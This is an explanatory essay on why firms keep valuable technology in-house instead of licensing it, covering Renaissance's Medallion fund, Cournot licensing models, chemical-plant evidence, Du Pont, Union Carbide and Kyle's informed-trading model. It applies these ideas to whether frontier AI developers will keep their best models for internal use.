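# Why some firms keep their best technology for their own use, and whether frontier AI developers will

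## What it means to keep a technology in-house

Firms that develop a valuable technology usually make money from it by selling it, licensing it or charging others to use it. Some firms instead keep it for their own operations, even though others would pay for it. A firm that licenses a method can still use it, so one that turns down a licence fee must expect to lose more from the buyer having the technology than the buyer would pay, or must have some other reason to refuse.

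The best-known cases come from finance and computing. Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, uses computers to trade on statistical patterns in prices. Its most famous fund, Medallion, is open only to the firm's employees, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*. Proprietary trading firms invest their own money rather than clients', and they keep their trading algorithms secret. For years, Google ran its search engine on systems it designed for storing data and spreading work over many machines, which other companies could not buy.

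AI developers may face the same choice. Until now they have sold their best models to any customer, but *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 column in the newsletter Big Technology, argued that they might do better to keep those models and sell only the products they build with them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disavowed the idea in an interview the same week.

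### What counts as in-house use

A firm keeps a technology in-house when it uses the technology in its own operations and gives outsiders no access to it. The firm may still sell what the technology produces. The alternative is to sell access, which lets outsiders use the technology for a fee, through a licence, rental or metered service, while the owner keeps control of it.

A firm can sell a product while keeping the tool that makes it in-house. Google offers search results to anyone but keeps the systems that produce them. *Famous Examples of Trade Secrets*, a blog post by the law firm Fisher Phillips, repeats a magazine's list that includes both Google's search algorithm and the Coca-Cola formula. In both cases, customers get the product without getting the secret behind it. The line is harder to draw with AI, but a useful test is whether customers can use the technology for their own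 purposes. People searching the web cannot run a program on Google's machines, but people using a chat assistant can have the model draft a contract or repair code, so they have access to the model, whatever the product is called. A patient taking a medicine that a developer discovered with its model would have no such access. By this test, a developer that closed its models to other software companies but kept selling a general coding assistant would have narrowed access without ending it.

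A firm may also sell a weaker version of its technology and keep only the best version in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI developers often disable or restrict capabilities in the systems they release, for instance by limiting a model's access to the internet or its ability to run code. Renaissance Technologies' funds for outside clients are a different product from its Medallion fund, rather than a weaker version of it. *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024), an obituary of Simons, calls the outside funds "more pedestrian", but the firm's *Form ADV* (2020), a brochure filed with US regulators, describes "materially different trading strategies" run on separate machines. Medallion trades over short periods in several kinds of asset, while one of the outside funds mostly holds shares.

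A firm can also delay selling a technology rather than refuse to sell it. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), staff at Anthropic appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before the public could, and staff at OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5. A developer that tests a model for some months before selling it postpones its income, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving it up. How much smaller depends on how quickly the technology becomes outdated. The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* estimates that freely available models catch up with the best ones in six to twelve months. If that is right, a six-month delay uses up at least half of the period in which a new model has no free substitute, and a one-year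 delay is almost the same as refusing to sell the model.

Finally, a firm may withhold a technology because it is dangerous. AI companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, but keep them from the public to prevent misuse, Stix and colleagues explain. This counts as in-house use because the firm uses the model itself, but the motive is not the profit from exclusivity. If someone found a reliable safeguard, a developer worried only about misuse would release the model, while one that earned more by having it alone would still withhold it. Until then, outsiders may not be able to tell which motive a developer has. OpenAI kept Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, to itself from late 2022 until early 2024 while using the prototype for safety research, so that case is part delay and part caution.

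### Refusing buyers and refusing investors

Renaissance made two decisions about Medallion for different reasons, though discussions of the fund often conflate them. It never offered its trading algorithms for sale, and much later it stopped letting outsiders invest in the fund that used them. Oster and Burton report that Simons stopped accepting new money from Medallion's clients in 1993 and removed outsiders entirely in 2005.

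Before then, an outside client had bought a share of Medallion's profits but not the method that earned them. In its 2020 brochure, Renaissance warns investors in all its funds that they will generally not see what a fund holds or trades, and that they take no part in managing it. Secrecy therefore explains why Renaissance would not sell the algorithms, but it does much less to explain why the firm removed outside investors from Medallion, since they had little to leak. That decision concerned the fund's size and whose money would fill it. Renaissance kept taking outside money for its other funds.

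An AI developer could keep its best model entirely to itself and still need investors to pay for the computers. It would then resemble Medallion in its early years, when the fund took clients' money but already kept its algorithms secret.

### Rent, and what wears it away

Suppose a second-hand book dealer has learnt to spot valuable first editions that stallholders at a Saturday market sell for the price of a paperback. She would normally make $100 on a Saturday, but with the first editions she makes $400. Economists call the extra $300 rent, meaning profit above what the same resources, here her time and cash, would earn in a competitive market. All the cases are about who collects the rent from a technology and how long that rent lasts.

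If the dealer teaches her trick to three friends, they will compete for the same books, and stallholders who notice the demand will raise their prices. The extra profit will shrink and be split among more people. Financial traders call this crowding. A trading signal is any pattern or piece of information that predicts a price well enough to trade on, and it becomes less profitable as more traders act on it. Each purchase pushes the price towards the level the signal predicted, which leaves a smaller gain for the next buyer. Renaissance Technologies lists crowding among the risks to its own funds. Other firms may develop similar models, and the damage is worst when those firms sell off their holdings.

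*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* proposes that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Two firms would then split half of what one firm could have earned alone, so each would get a quarter. With four firms, each would get a sixteenth. The essay offers no data for that exact proportion, and real signals may not follow it. But the total value of a trading signal does fall as more firms get it, unlike that of a spreadsheet program, which adds up one firm's accounts just as well when a competitor has bought it too.

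Capacity sets a limit even for a trader who has a signal all to herself. The book dealer cannot make ten times as much by bringing ten times the cash, because the market has only so many first editions. In the same way, a fund that buys heavily moves the price against itself. Its capacity is the amount of capital beyond which the strategy's total profit stops rising. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let a strategy earn 10 percent on a very small sum, and let the return on all the money fall by one percentage point for each million dollars invested:

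| Capital | Return | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9% | $90,000 |
| $4 million | 6% | $240,000 |
| $5 million | 5% | $250,000 |
| $6 million | 4% | $240,000 |

The strategy's capacity is $5 million. At $6 million it still makes money, but less in total than at $5 million, so a fund that already has $5 million of its own has no use for outside money. Simons restricted access to Medallion for a similar reason. Oster and Burton write that he believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large.

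### What an owner needs besides the technology

Complementary assets are the other things an owner must have to profit from a technology. A book dealer who can spot first editions, for example, also needs collectors to sell to, a shop and cash to buy stock. Complementary assets include factories and licences for a manufacturer, and customers and data for a software company.

The term "complementary assets" comes from research on why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* treats complementary assets and the "regime of appropriability" as two of its basic building blocks. The regime of appropriability is roughly how far the nature of the technology and the law allow an innovator to keep the profits. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, name the same two factors as the main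 drivers of an innovator's rents and stress that they interact. For example, if anyone could learn the dealer's trick in an afternoon, most of the money would go to whoever had the best list of collectors. An owner without the complementary assets has a strong reason to sell access to someone who has them, because the technology would otherwise sit mostly idle.

Trade secret law gives owners some protection against copying. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, gives the example in its *Frequently Asked Questions* of a company with a cheaper way of manufacturing its goods. The company tells only a few people about the process, makes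 clear to them that it is confidential, controls access to it, and has partners sign confidentiality agreements. A competitor who steals the process breaks the law.

Trade secret law does not stop a competitor from working out a secret independently or by taking apart a product it has bought. WIPO therefore recommends secrecy more for manufacturing processes than for products, which can reveal their secrets to anyone who buys them. This favours in-house use, because the owner does not have to release the technology itself. Selling a secret is also difficult, because a buyer has to see it to judge its value, so the seller must get a confidentiality agreement signed before bargaining starts. Keeping a secret costs money too. According to the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property, Coca-Cola has to split up production so that each employee knows only part of the process.

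### Frontier models and internal deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers mostly sell access to such models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The fee usually depends on the amount of text processed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this outside access as tiered, metered and logged, with limited permissions. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

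The API weakens one of the usual objections to selling a secret, since the buyer can try the technology without seeing how it works. But competitors can still learn from the model's answers by training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* lists this as one reason a lead is so short.

Researchers and AI companies use the phrase "internal deployment" for a developer's own use of its models. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper exclude systems still being built and count only those already performing tasks and generating value. Staff may get more from a model than customers do. An internal system might read the company's private code, change experimental code or start training another model. Meta deployed TestGen-LLM, an AI tool for software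 testing, only inside the company, for work on Facebook and Instagram.

Pistillo calls internal deployment an umbrella term and points out that the exclusivity may be temporary or permanent. The term covers both a developer whose engineers use a model for two months before its launch and a developer that never intends to sell its model, so internal deployment alone is a poor guide to commercial strategy. In-house use is an alternative to selling only when the developer gives up sales it could have made.

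### Four questions for every case

Whether an owner gains by keeping a technology depends mainly on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the technology lose value when others have it? A trading signal does, through crowding. If a technology is just as useful to its owner after a sale, the fee is close to pure gain, unless the buyer competes with the owner in some other way.

2. Can the owner exploit it alone? This depends on complementary assets and also on breadth. A fund needs little beyond capital and access to markets to use a signal. A general-purpose technology may have uses in hundreds of industries, and its owner may know only a few of them.

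3. Can it stay secret in use? Refusing to sell achieves little if rivals can infer the method from the product, hire away the people who know it, or arrive at the same idea independently a few months later.

4. Does the owner need outsiders' money? An owner that can pay its own way is free to turn away customers and investors alike. One that cannot has to offer investors a return, and sales are the most familiar way to show that a return is coming. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still spending more cash than they take in, at valuations of about $900 billion each.

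## When using a technology pays better than licensing it

### Who profits from an invention

In his 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece argued that an inventor's profit depends on complementary assets and on how easily others can copy the invention. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* adds that it also depends on whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, the basic form that nearly every producer uses.

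According to *Teece (1986)* (2010), a wiki's notes on Teece's 1986 paper, patents protect manufacturing processes especially poorly. This strengthens the case for keeping such processes secret. Secrecy works best for tacit know-how, which people can pass on only by demonstrating it.

According to *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing* (Arora and Ceccagnoli, 2006), Teece recommended licensing mainly to inventors who have strong patents but lack complementary assets. An inventor who already has the factories and customers should usually use the invention rather than license it.

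### Why ideas are hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer needs to see a secret before he can judge its value, but once he has seen it, he has no need to pay for it. Even if he does pay, he can reproduce the information at little or no cost, so a single sale may end the owner's monopoly. Someone selling a tip about share prices would face both problems.

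Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the "only effective monopoly" is for the original owner to use the information. This is an early argument for in-house use, but he was not enthusiastic about it. The owner may be worse than others at exploiting the information, any productive use reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Arrow's argument therefore shows that selling an idea is hard, but not that keeping it is lucrative.

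A patent makes licensing easier because the inventor can describe the invention without losing the right to it. Arora and Ceccagnoli studied a 1994 survey of American industrial research and found that about 40 percent of the firms that patented also licensed, compared with 12 percent of those that did not. But stronger patents led to more licensing only among firms that lacked specialised complementary assets, such as factories or sales networks built for that kind of product. Firms that had those assets patented more and licensed less. Better protection makes a licence safer to sell but also makes exclusive use more profitable.

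### Fees against lost profits

Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, split that calculation into two effects. The revenue effect is the fees the owner earns from the licensee. The rent dissipation effect is the profit the owner loses in its own market because the licensee now competes there. Licensing pays if the fees exceed the lost profit.

Let π(N) be the profit of each firm when N equally efficient firms make a product. Before it sells a licence, the owner earns π(N). Afterwards there are N+1 firms, each earning π(N+1). If the owner can charge the licensee a fee equal to its whole profit, it receives π(N+1) twice, once from its own factory and once as the fee. One more licence therefore changes the owner's profit by

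2π(N+1) − π(N)

and is worth selling if the result is positive.

To put numbers on this, we need to know how fast profits fall as firms enter. Economists often assume Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If a firm produces x and its rivals together produce R, it earns x(1 − R − x), which is highest when x = (1 − R)/2. When all N firms do this, each produces 1/(N+1). The price is also 1/(N+1), so each firm's profit is 1/(N+1)².

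A monopolist then earns 1/4. If it licenses its process to one other firm, each of the two earns 1/9 and the owner collects both profits, or 2/9, which is 0.028 less than it earned alone. In an industry with two firms, each earns 1/9. If one of them licenses a third firm, each of the three earns 1/16 and the licensor collects 2/16, which is 0.014 more than it earned before.

The table shows the same calculation for a market in which a monopolist would make $36 million. The last column shows the share of the licensee's profit that the owner must get as a fee to break even.

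| Firms before the licence | Profit per firm before | Profit per firm after | Licensor's gain if it takes all the licensee's profit | Break-even fee, as a share of the licensee's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36.0m | $16.0m | −$4.0m | 125% |
| 2 | $16.0m | $9.0m | +$2.0m | 78% |
| 3 | $9.0m | $5.8m | +$2.5m | 56% |
| 4 | $5.8m | $4.0m | +$2.2m | 44% |
| 5 | $4.0m | $2.9m | +$1.9m | 36% |

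The monopolist loses by licensing because it bears all the damage from the new competitor. Its factory makes $20 million less, and the licensee can pay at most $16 million. When there are two incumbents, the licensee's arrival costs each of them $7 million. The licensor receives a $9 million fee, which more than covers its own loss, and it has no reason to consider the other incumbent's loss. Even counting the fee, the two incumbents' joint profit falls from $32 million to $27 million.

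The other incumbent now has a reason to license as well. If it does nothing, it earns $9 million. If it licenses a fourth producer, it earns about $5.8 million from its own production and the same amount from its licensee, for a total of about $11.5 million. The first licensor's income also falls to $11.5 million. Neither firm would gain by cancelling only its own licence, yet both earn less than the $16 million they began with. Arora and Fosfuri prove that, among similar innovators, the possibility of licensing lowers everyone's profit. That gives technology owners a motive to collude, and Arora and Fosfuri mention that European chemical firms strictly controlled licensing when cartels were widespread before the Second World War.

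For some combinations of contract costs and product similarity, the model has two possible outcomes. Either all firms license or none do, because each firm does best to follow the others when they all make the same choice. Two industries with the same costs and customers could therefore differ in whether their firms license.

Competition in the product market gives the owner a reason to license, even if its competitors have no technology of their own to sell. With two incumbents, a licence to a third firm raises the share of the market supplied with the licensor's technology from half to two-thirds, at the other incumbent's expense.

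The fees are the weak point of the example, because an owner with one competitor has to collect 78 percent of the licensee's profit to break even. Arora and Fosfuri cite evidence that licensors on average get only part of the profit their licences generate. Licensing is therefore marginal when there are only two or three producers, which matters for AI if only a few developers have comparable models. With more producers, the owner can accept a much smaller share.

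Licensing can pay better than building another factory, even though the owner would keep all of the profit from the factory. In Cournot competition, a firm with two factories would hold back output at the second to protect the price it gets at the first, and its rivals know this. An independent licensee has no reason to hold back, so rivals cut their own output when it enters. Much of the gain from licensing comes from this commitment to produce more. An owner that can commit in another way, such as by building a large plant that it would be foolish to leave idle, has less need of a licensee.

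Arora and Fosfuri find that licensing can also pay when firms compete by setting prices, so the general result does not depend on the Cournot assumption, though the figures in the table do.

### Where to expect more licensing

Licensing should be more common when firms' products are similar. If each firm's process makes a distinct product, a licensee will make the licensor's variety and take customers mainly from the licensor. If the varieties do not compete at all, each owner is a monopolist in its own niche and the first row of the table applies.

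Low contract costs also encourage licensing. An owner has to find a licensee, negotiate terms and teach the licensee's staff, all of which comes out of the fee. If these costs came to $2.1 million per licence in the example, a firm would license in an industry of three or four producers, but not in one of two or five. With identical products and no contract costs, each of two rivals would always want one more producer using its technology than the other had, so the number of licences would never stabilise.

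A research laboratory that makes no products has no sales to lose, so it gains from any licensing fee above the cost of the contract. When such a laboratory exists, a producer can no longer keep a newcomer out by refusing to license, because the newcomer can get a similar process from the laboratory. The producer then faces the extra competition without earning the fee.

### Evidence from chemical plants

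The chemical industry is a good place to test these predictions because firms often have several competing processes for the same product, and trade publications report who built each plant and whose technology it used. *The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) uses a database of more than 36,000 plants to study 153 large firms from North America, Japan and Western Europe. It covers 107 products, mostly bulk chemicals such as ammonia and acetic acid.

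To identify the firms that could have licensed a process, he counted a firm as having the technology for a product if, between 1980 and 1985, it had either licensed a process for making it or built a plant with its own. He then counted how many plants other companies built under licence from that firm between 1986 and 1996, in each of seven regions of the world. The data covered 1,748 combinations of firm, product and region, averaging about one licence for every three combinations. His statistical model also accounted for factors such as growth in demand, the number of possible licensees and whether the firm had licensed that product before.

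Licensing rose with the number of other firms that had a process to offer, up to about six, and then fell. Going from no such rivals to five raised the rate of licensing by about 50 percent. Fosfuri expected the fall because many sellers compete fees down below the cost of a contract and have to share a limited number of buyers.

Firms with a large market share licensed less, as the theory implies, because a price cut hurts a firm more when it sells a lot. Fosfuri estimates that licensing falls by about 40 percent when a firm's share rises from 5 to 10 percent, and by the same amount when the distinctness of the products rises by one standard deviation. The paper's coefficients imply reductions nearer 28 and 56 percent, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes.

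The study has other weaknesses, several of which Fosfuri points out. He had no direct measure of how much products differed, so he combined three indirect ones, such as the number of raw materials from which firms could make the product. He estimated market shares from plant capacity. His sample included only large established companies, not small firms or specialist technology suppliers, so he could not test whether research laboratories license more than producers do. Because he did not run an experiment, something he did not measure may have influenced both the number of technology owners and their willingness to license. Still, the pattern held when he divided the world into ten regions instead of seven, and it would be hard to explain if firms licensed only when they lacked factories.

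### Du Pont and Union Carbide

Du Pont, an American chemical company, used its technology for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to expand its own production. In April 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of trying to monopolise the American market. According to the case record (FTC 1980), Du Pont produced more than 40 percent of US output, and the four largest firms together produced more than 80 percent. The complaint alleged that since at least 1972 Du Pont had planned to add enough capacity to capture nearly all the growth in demand through the 1980s, with prices designed to hold back smaller producers.

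Washington Monthly's *Stuck on Baltic Place* (1979), a sarcastic article about the case, described the plan as cutting the price, still making a profit and building factories to make more of the pigment. This suggests that Du Pont had lower costs than its competitors. In its complaint, the Commission did not accuse Du Pont of refusing to license, but the remedies it was considering included making the company license all its titanium dioxide technology royalty-free and sell some of its plants. In October 1980 the Commission dismissed the case, calling Du Pont's conduct reasonable and "consistent with its own technological capacity and market opportunities", so the company did not have to share the process.

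In the table, every firm has equally good technology. To see the effect of a cost advantage, suppose instead that there are two producers, one with no costs and the other with a cost of c per unit. The first earns (1+c)²/9 and the second (1−2c)²/9. If the first licenses its process to the second, each earns 1/9 before any fee, and the most the second will pay is the increase in its own profit. Licensing therefore pays the first firm only if c is below 0.4, which is 40 percent of the highest price any customer would pay. If the advantage is larger, the first firm earns more by refusing to license and keeping its competitor's costs high. Arora and Fosfuri cite earlier models in which an innovator that also makes the product licenses only minor innovations. Fosfuri likewise expects that a firm with an unusually cheap process may refuse to license it even when others are selling inferior ones.

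Du Pont's choice fits this reasoning. It had a large market share to protect, and it could build the plants itself. Building new plants also committed it to high output, as licensing does for other firms. Du Pont was still willing to license some technology. Arora and Fosfuri list it as a competitor of BP in selling technology for making polyethylene, a common plastic.

Union Carbide, another American chemical company, took the opposite course with Unipol, its process for making polyethylene and a related plastic, polypropylene. It licensed Unipol widely and, according to Fosfuri, led the market in licensing polyethylene technology. *Licensing in the Presence of Competing Technologies* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1998) reports that critics in the 1980s claimed the licensing had reduced profits for both the industry and Union Carbide.

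The critics may have been right about the profits but wrong about the decision to license. In the example with two incumbents, both firms earn less than they would have if neither had licensed, but Union Carbide could not by itself ensure that nobody licensed. Fosfuri counts about 25 polyethylene technologies on offer, so a plastics maker that Union Carbide turned away could have gone to another supplier. Its actual profits should be compared with what it would have earned by refusing to license while its competitors continued, which nobody can observe. The case is therefore consistent with the model but does not prove that licensing was the better choice.

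Union Carbide's record in ethylene glycol, which goes into antifreeze, is more telling because it shows the same company choosing differently. Union Carbide was the world's largest producer, and for years it kept its process for its own plants. Scientific Design, an engineering firm that made no ethylene glycol and so had no sales of its own to protect, licensed a competing process aggressively, and plants using that process came to hold the largest share of capacity. Union Carbide eventually began to license too, though very selectively. Fosfuri attributes the change to Scientific Design.

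BP divided its products in much the same way. In acetic acid, where it had strong technology and a substantial market share, it usually granted licences only to reach markets it could not otherwise enter. In polyethylene, where its share was small and there were many other processes available, it licensed aggressively. Fosfuri chose these examples to illustrate his theory, so they are weaker evidence for it than his statistics.

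### Motives outside the model

Some owners license their technology because they want it to become a standard. A telephone system becomes more useful to each customer as more people join, so its owner may gain from licensing the technology even to competitors. Arora and Fosfuri set this motive aside. Fosfuri chose to study mature chemicals partly because companies usually compete over standards earlier in a product's life, but he concedes that he could not rule out such competition as a reason for some of the licensing he found.

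The model also leaves out learning. Customers use a technology in conditions that its owner would never meet in its own operations, and the owner can learn from their complaints what to improve. An owner that keeps the technology to itself gives up this feedback as well as the licensing fees. Licensees learn too, and sometimes use what they learn to compete with the owner. Fosfuri recounts how RCA, an American electronics company, licensed its colour television technology to Japanese firms for use only in Japan. The firms soon mastered it and competed with RCA in the United States.

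A licence may go unsold because nobody inside the company has a reason to sell it. *Managing Licensing in a Market for Technology* (Arora, Fosfuri and Roende, 2012) models a large corporation in which the business unit that uses a technology also decides whether to license it. Because the company rewards the unit more for product profits than for licensing fees, the unit passes up licences that would benefit the company as a whole. In-house use is therefore weak evidence that a company has compared the two options and found exclusivity more profitable.

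Finally, an owner may be unable to expand fast enough alone. The firms in the worked example can produce as much as they like at no cost, but a real manufacturer needs capital, staff and several years to build a plant. If it can build one plant a year while customers want ten, it earns nothing from the other nine unless someone else builds them. A licensee that serves those customers takes little business from the owner, at least until the owner could have served them itself. Fosfuri found more licensing where demand for new plants was growing faster, which is consistent with growth reducing the harm a licensee does to the owner. But Du Pont did not share its process even though demand was growing, because it planned to build the new capacity itself.

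## Proprietary trading firms: signals that lose value when shared

A chemical company that refuses to license its process can grow by building more plants and selling more of the product. A firm that can predict share prices has less room to grow, because its trading profits come from other traders' losses. When a second firm gets the same prediction, the two compete for the same profits and usually earn less in total than the first would have earned alone.

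### Trading with the firm's own money

Jane Street is one of the largest proprietary trading firms, which have no outside investors. It describes itself as a "quantitative trading firm and liquidity provider". A liquidity provider, or market maker, offers to both buy and sell the same asset, and earns the small gap between its two prices. Its customers get a quick trade without getting the system that chose the prices.

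Jane Street had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, a record for the firm, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* gives revenue of $16.1 billion and a profit of $10.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026. By the end of July the firm had passed its 2025 total, despite losing about $15 billion that month.

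These figures overstate what Jane Street's trading algorithms earn. Mint's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* explains that the 2025 total includes gains on long-term investments, and the firm was an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic. The July loss came partly from its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies.

Jane Street borrows money from outsiders. In August 2026 it sold $14.6 billion of bonds, and according to Mint the buyers included the fund managers Fidelity and Capital Group. Bondholders receive fixed interest, so the owners keep whatever the trading earns beyond that. A firm that can borrow on such terms can raise capital without giving investors a share of the rent.

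### What a prediction is worth to one trader

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard way to work out the value of a prediction. In its model, one trader knows exactly what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders, so they cannot tell which orders come from the informed trader. They protect themselves by raising the price when there is more buying than selling and lowering it when there is less.

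Suppose everyone else expects a share to be worth $100, but the trader knows that it will be worth $102. Suppose also that every million shares of net buying raises the price by $1, and that the noise traders' orders cancel out. If the trader buys half a million shares, the price rises to $100.50 and the trader makes $750,000. An order for a million shares raises the price to $101 and makes $1 million. An order for 1.5 million raises it to $101.50 and makes $750,000 again. The best order is therefore a million shares, even if the trader has the cash to buy more.

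The $1 in this example depends on how much the market makers stand to lose to the informed trader. They compete until they break even on average, so they must recover those losses from the noise traders. Let λ be the change in price for each share of net buying. If the noise traders place a net order of u shares, they move the price against themselves by λu and lose λu². Their average loss is λσu², where σu is the standard deviation of their net order, a measure of how much uninformed trading there is. If σu is a million shares, the noise traders lose $1 million on average, which is the informed trader's average profit.

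Cespa (2006), in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, calls trading on private signals a zero-sum game. The buyer of a signal can only gain a share of the noise traders' losses, whereas the licensee of a chemical process can make something customers want and pay the seller from the proceeds. The trading may benefit society by making prices more accurate, but nobody pays the seller for that benefit.

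A market maker's technology similarly loses value when rivals have it. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews models in which market makers with the same information compete until they expect no profit. A firm such as Jane Street can earn a profit by pricing more accurately than its competitors, but it would lose that advantage if it sold them its pricing system.

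### Crowding in Kyle's model

Now let N traders have the same perfect signal. Write d for the gap between the share's true value and the value everyone else expects. If one trader buys x shares and the others buy R between them, that trader expects to make

x(d − λ(x + R))

which is highest when x = (d − λR)/2λ. When all N traders follow this rule, each buys d/((N+1)λ). Apart from λ, this is the same algebra as for the chemical producers in the Cournot example.

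Together the traders make Nd²/((N+1)²λ). The average of d² is σv², where σv is the standard deviation of the share's value, a measure of how uncertain it is. Because the market makers break even, the traders' average profit must equal the noise traders' average loss, λσu². Setting the two equal gives

λ = (σv/σu) × √N/(N+1)

and therefore

total profit = σvσu × √N/(N+1).

For N = 1, this is Kyle's original result. The table again uses a σv of $2 and a σu of one million shares.

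| Traders with the signal | Total profit, in units of σvσu | Total profit in the example | Profit per trader in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.47 | $943,000 | $471,000 |
| 4 | 0.40 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | 0.29 | $575,000 | $57,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | $198,000 | $2,000 |

An owner who sold the signal to one buyer and collected the buyer's entire profit as a fee would still lose $57,000. Selling it to 99 buyers on the same terms would lose about $800,000. The traders' combined profit falls because each one ignores how its own purchases raise the price for the others. On average, a lone trader moves the price halfway to the true value, two traders move it two-thirds of the way, and ten move it ten-elevenths of the way, which leaves little gap for anyone to profit from.

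The loss from the first sale is only 6 percent, though, which seems too small to explain much secrecy. The inverse-proportion rule in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* implies a far larger loss, since it would leave two firms only half of the original profit to share, compared with 94 percent in Kyle's model with a single round of trading. The loss is small partly because the calculation unrealistically lets the seller collect all of the buyer's profit as a fee. If the seller could collect only half, the first sale would cost it about $293,000.

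### Why repeated trading makes sharing more costly

A trader with a lasting signal can use it gradually. According to Vives, buying early brings profit sooner but reduces later profits by revealing information through the price. A lone trader can manage this trade-off by buying a little at a time, so that noise traders' orders hide its own. Two traders with the same signal cannot wait in this way, because each wants to buy before the other has raised the price.

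The next table shows total profits, in units of σvσu, when the same amount of noise trading happens in one round, in two equal rounds or continuously. The figures for two rounds come from solving Kyle's equations for several traders.

| Traders with the signal | One round | Two rounds | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.57 | close to 0 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.27 | close to 0 |

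A lone informed trader earns twice as much by trading gradually as by trading in a single round. Vives explains that under continuous trading, price impact (λ) stays constant and the price reaches the true value only at the end. This requires λ to equal σv/σu, twice its single-round value, so the noise traders lose twice as much.

The opposite happens when several traders know the true value. Vives reports a 1992 result by Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam that, as the interval between trading rounds shrinks to zero, the price immediately reflects all the traders' information. Nobody can then profit from knowing the true value. In this setting, selling the signal once destroys nearly all its value, and even a fee equal to the buyer's full profit would earn the seller almost nothing.

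How much a firm loses by sharing a signal therefore depends heavily on how many times the signal's holders can trade before the information becomes public. They can trade many times in markets where computers trade thousands of times a second, although a signal that lasts only a few milliseconds may still allow just one trade.

There is some evidence that people with exclusive information trade patiently. Cespa cites a 1992 study by Lisa Meulbroek of 183 cases of illegal insider trading in the United States between 1979 and 1989. On average, the insiders traded on about three separate days, about 13 days before the news became public. Prices rose considerably more on those days than on days with neither insider trading nor news, as would be expected if trading reveals information. But insiders who break the law may also spread out their orders to avoid attracting attention, and their information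 is usually about one company's news rather than a statistical pattern that recurs for years.

Even when nobody else has the signal, a trader gains from keeping its orders secret. Vives describes a version of the model in which the trader has to publish each trade before the next round begins. Orders based only on the signal would reveal it, so the trader adds random buying and selling, which accounts for half of the variation in its orders in every round but the last. His equations imply a total profit of 0.50 however many rounds there are, compared with nearly 1.00 for a trader who can act often and in secret. Such a trader would therefore lose about half its profit by publishing its orders, even if it never explained the method behind them.

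### Selling a blurred signal

The owner of a signal can reduce crowding by selling only part of what it knows. In *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (1988) and related papers, Admati and Pfleiderer studied a monopolist who sells information either directly, as an investment adviser does, or indirectly, as a mutual fund does by trading for its clients. An indirect sale keeps the signal hidden. Medallion's outside clients had roughly this arrangement before Renaissance removed them.

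Cespa describes a direct sale in which the seller knows the true value but gives each buyer a signal with a different random error. Buyers cannot fully trust their signals, so they place smaller orders. The seller chooses the amount of error so that the buyers together respond to the information exactly as strongly as one fully informed trader would. With a single round of trading, the price is then as accurate as if the seller had traded alone, and noise traders lose the same amount.

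The seller does not earn as much, however. The buyers dislike risk, and a blurred signal will sometimes lose them money, so they will not pay their full expected profit for it. Cespa's formula puts the total fee at

(γ/2) × ln(1 + Π/γ)

where Π is the expected trading profit and γ measures how much risk the buyers as a group will tolerate, in dollars. Since ln(1 + z) is never more than z, the fee is never more than half of Π. In the example, Π is $1 million. Buyers with a γ of $1 million would pay $347,000 in total, and buyers with a γ of $10 million would pay $477,000. Blurring the signal prevents crowding, but the owner gives up at least half of the profit to compensate the buyers for risk.

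That may still be a good deal for an owner who dislikes risk, because the buyers pay the fee before they trade, whereas the profit from trading is uncertain. A lone analyst with modest savings might reasonably prefer a certain $477,000 to a gamble that makes $1 million on average. A large trading firm has much less reason to accept. It makes so many trades that gains and losses on individual signals mostly cancel out, although it can still lose a great deal when several positions go wrong together, as Jane Street did in July.

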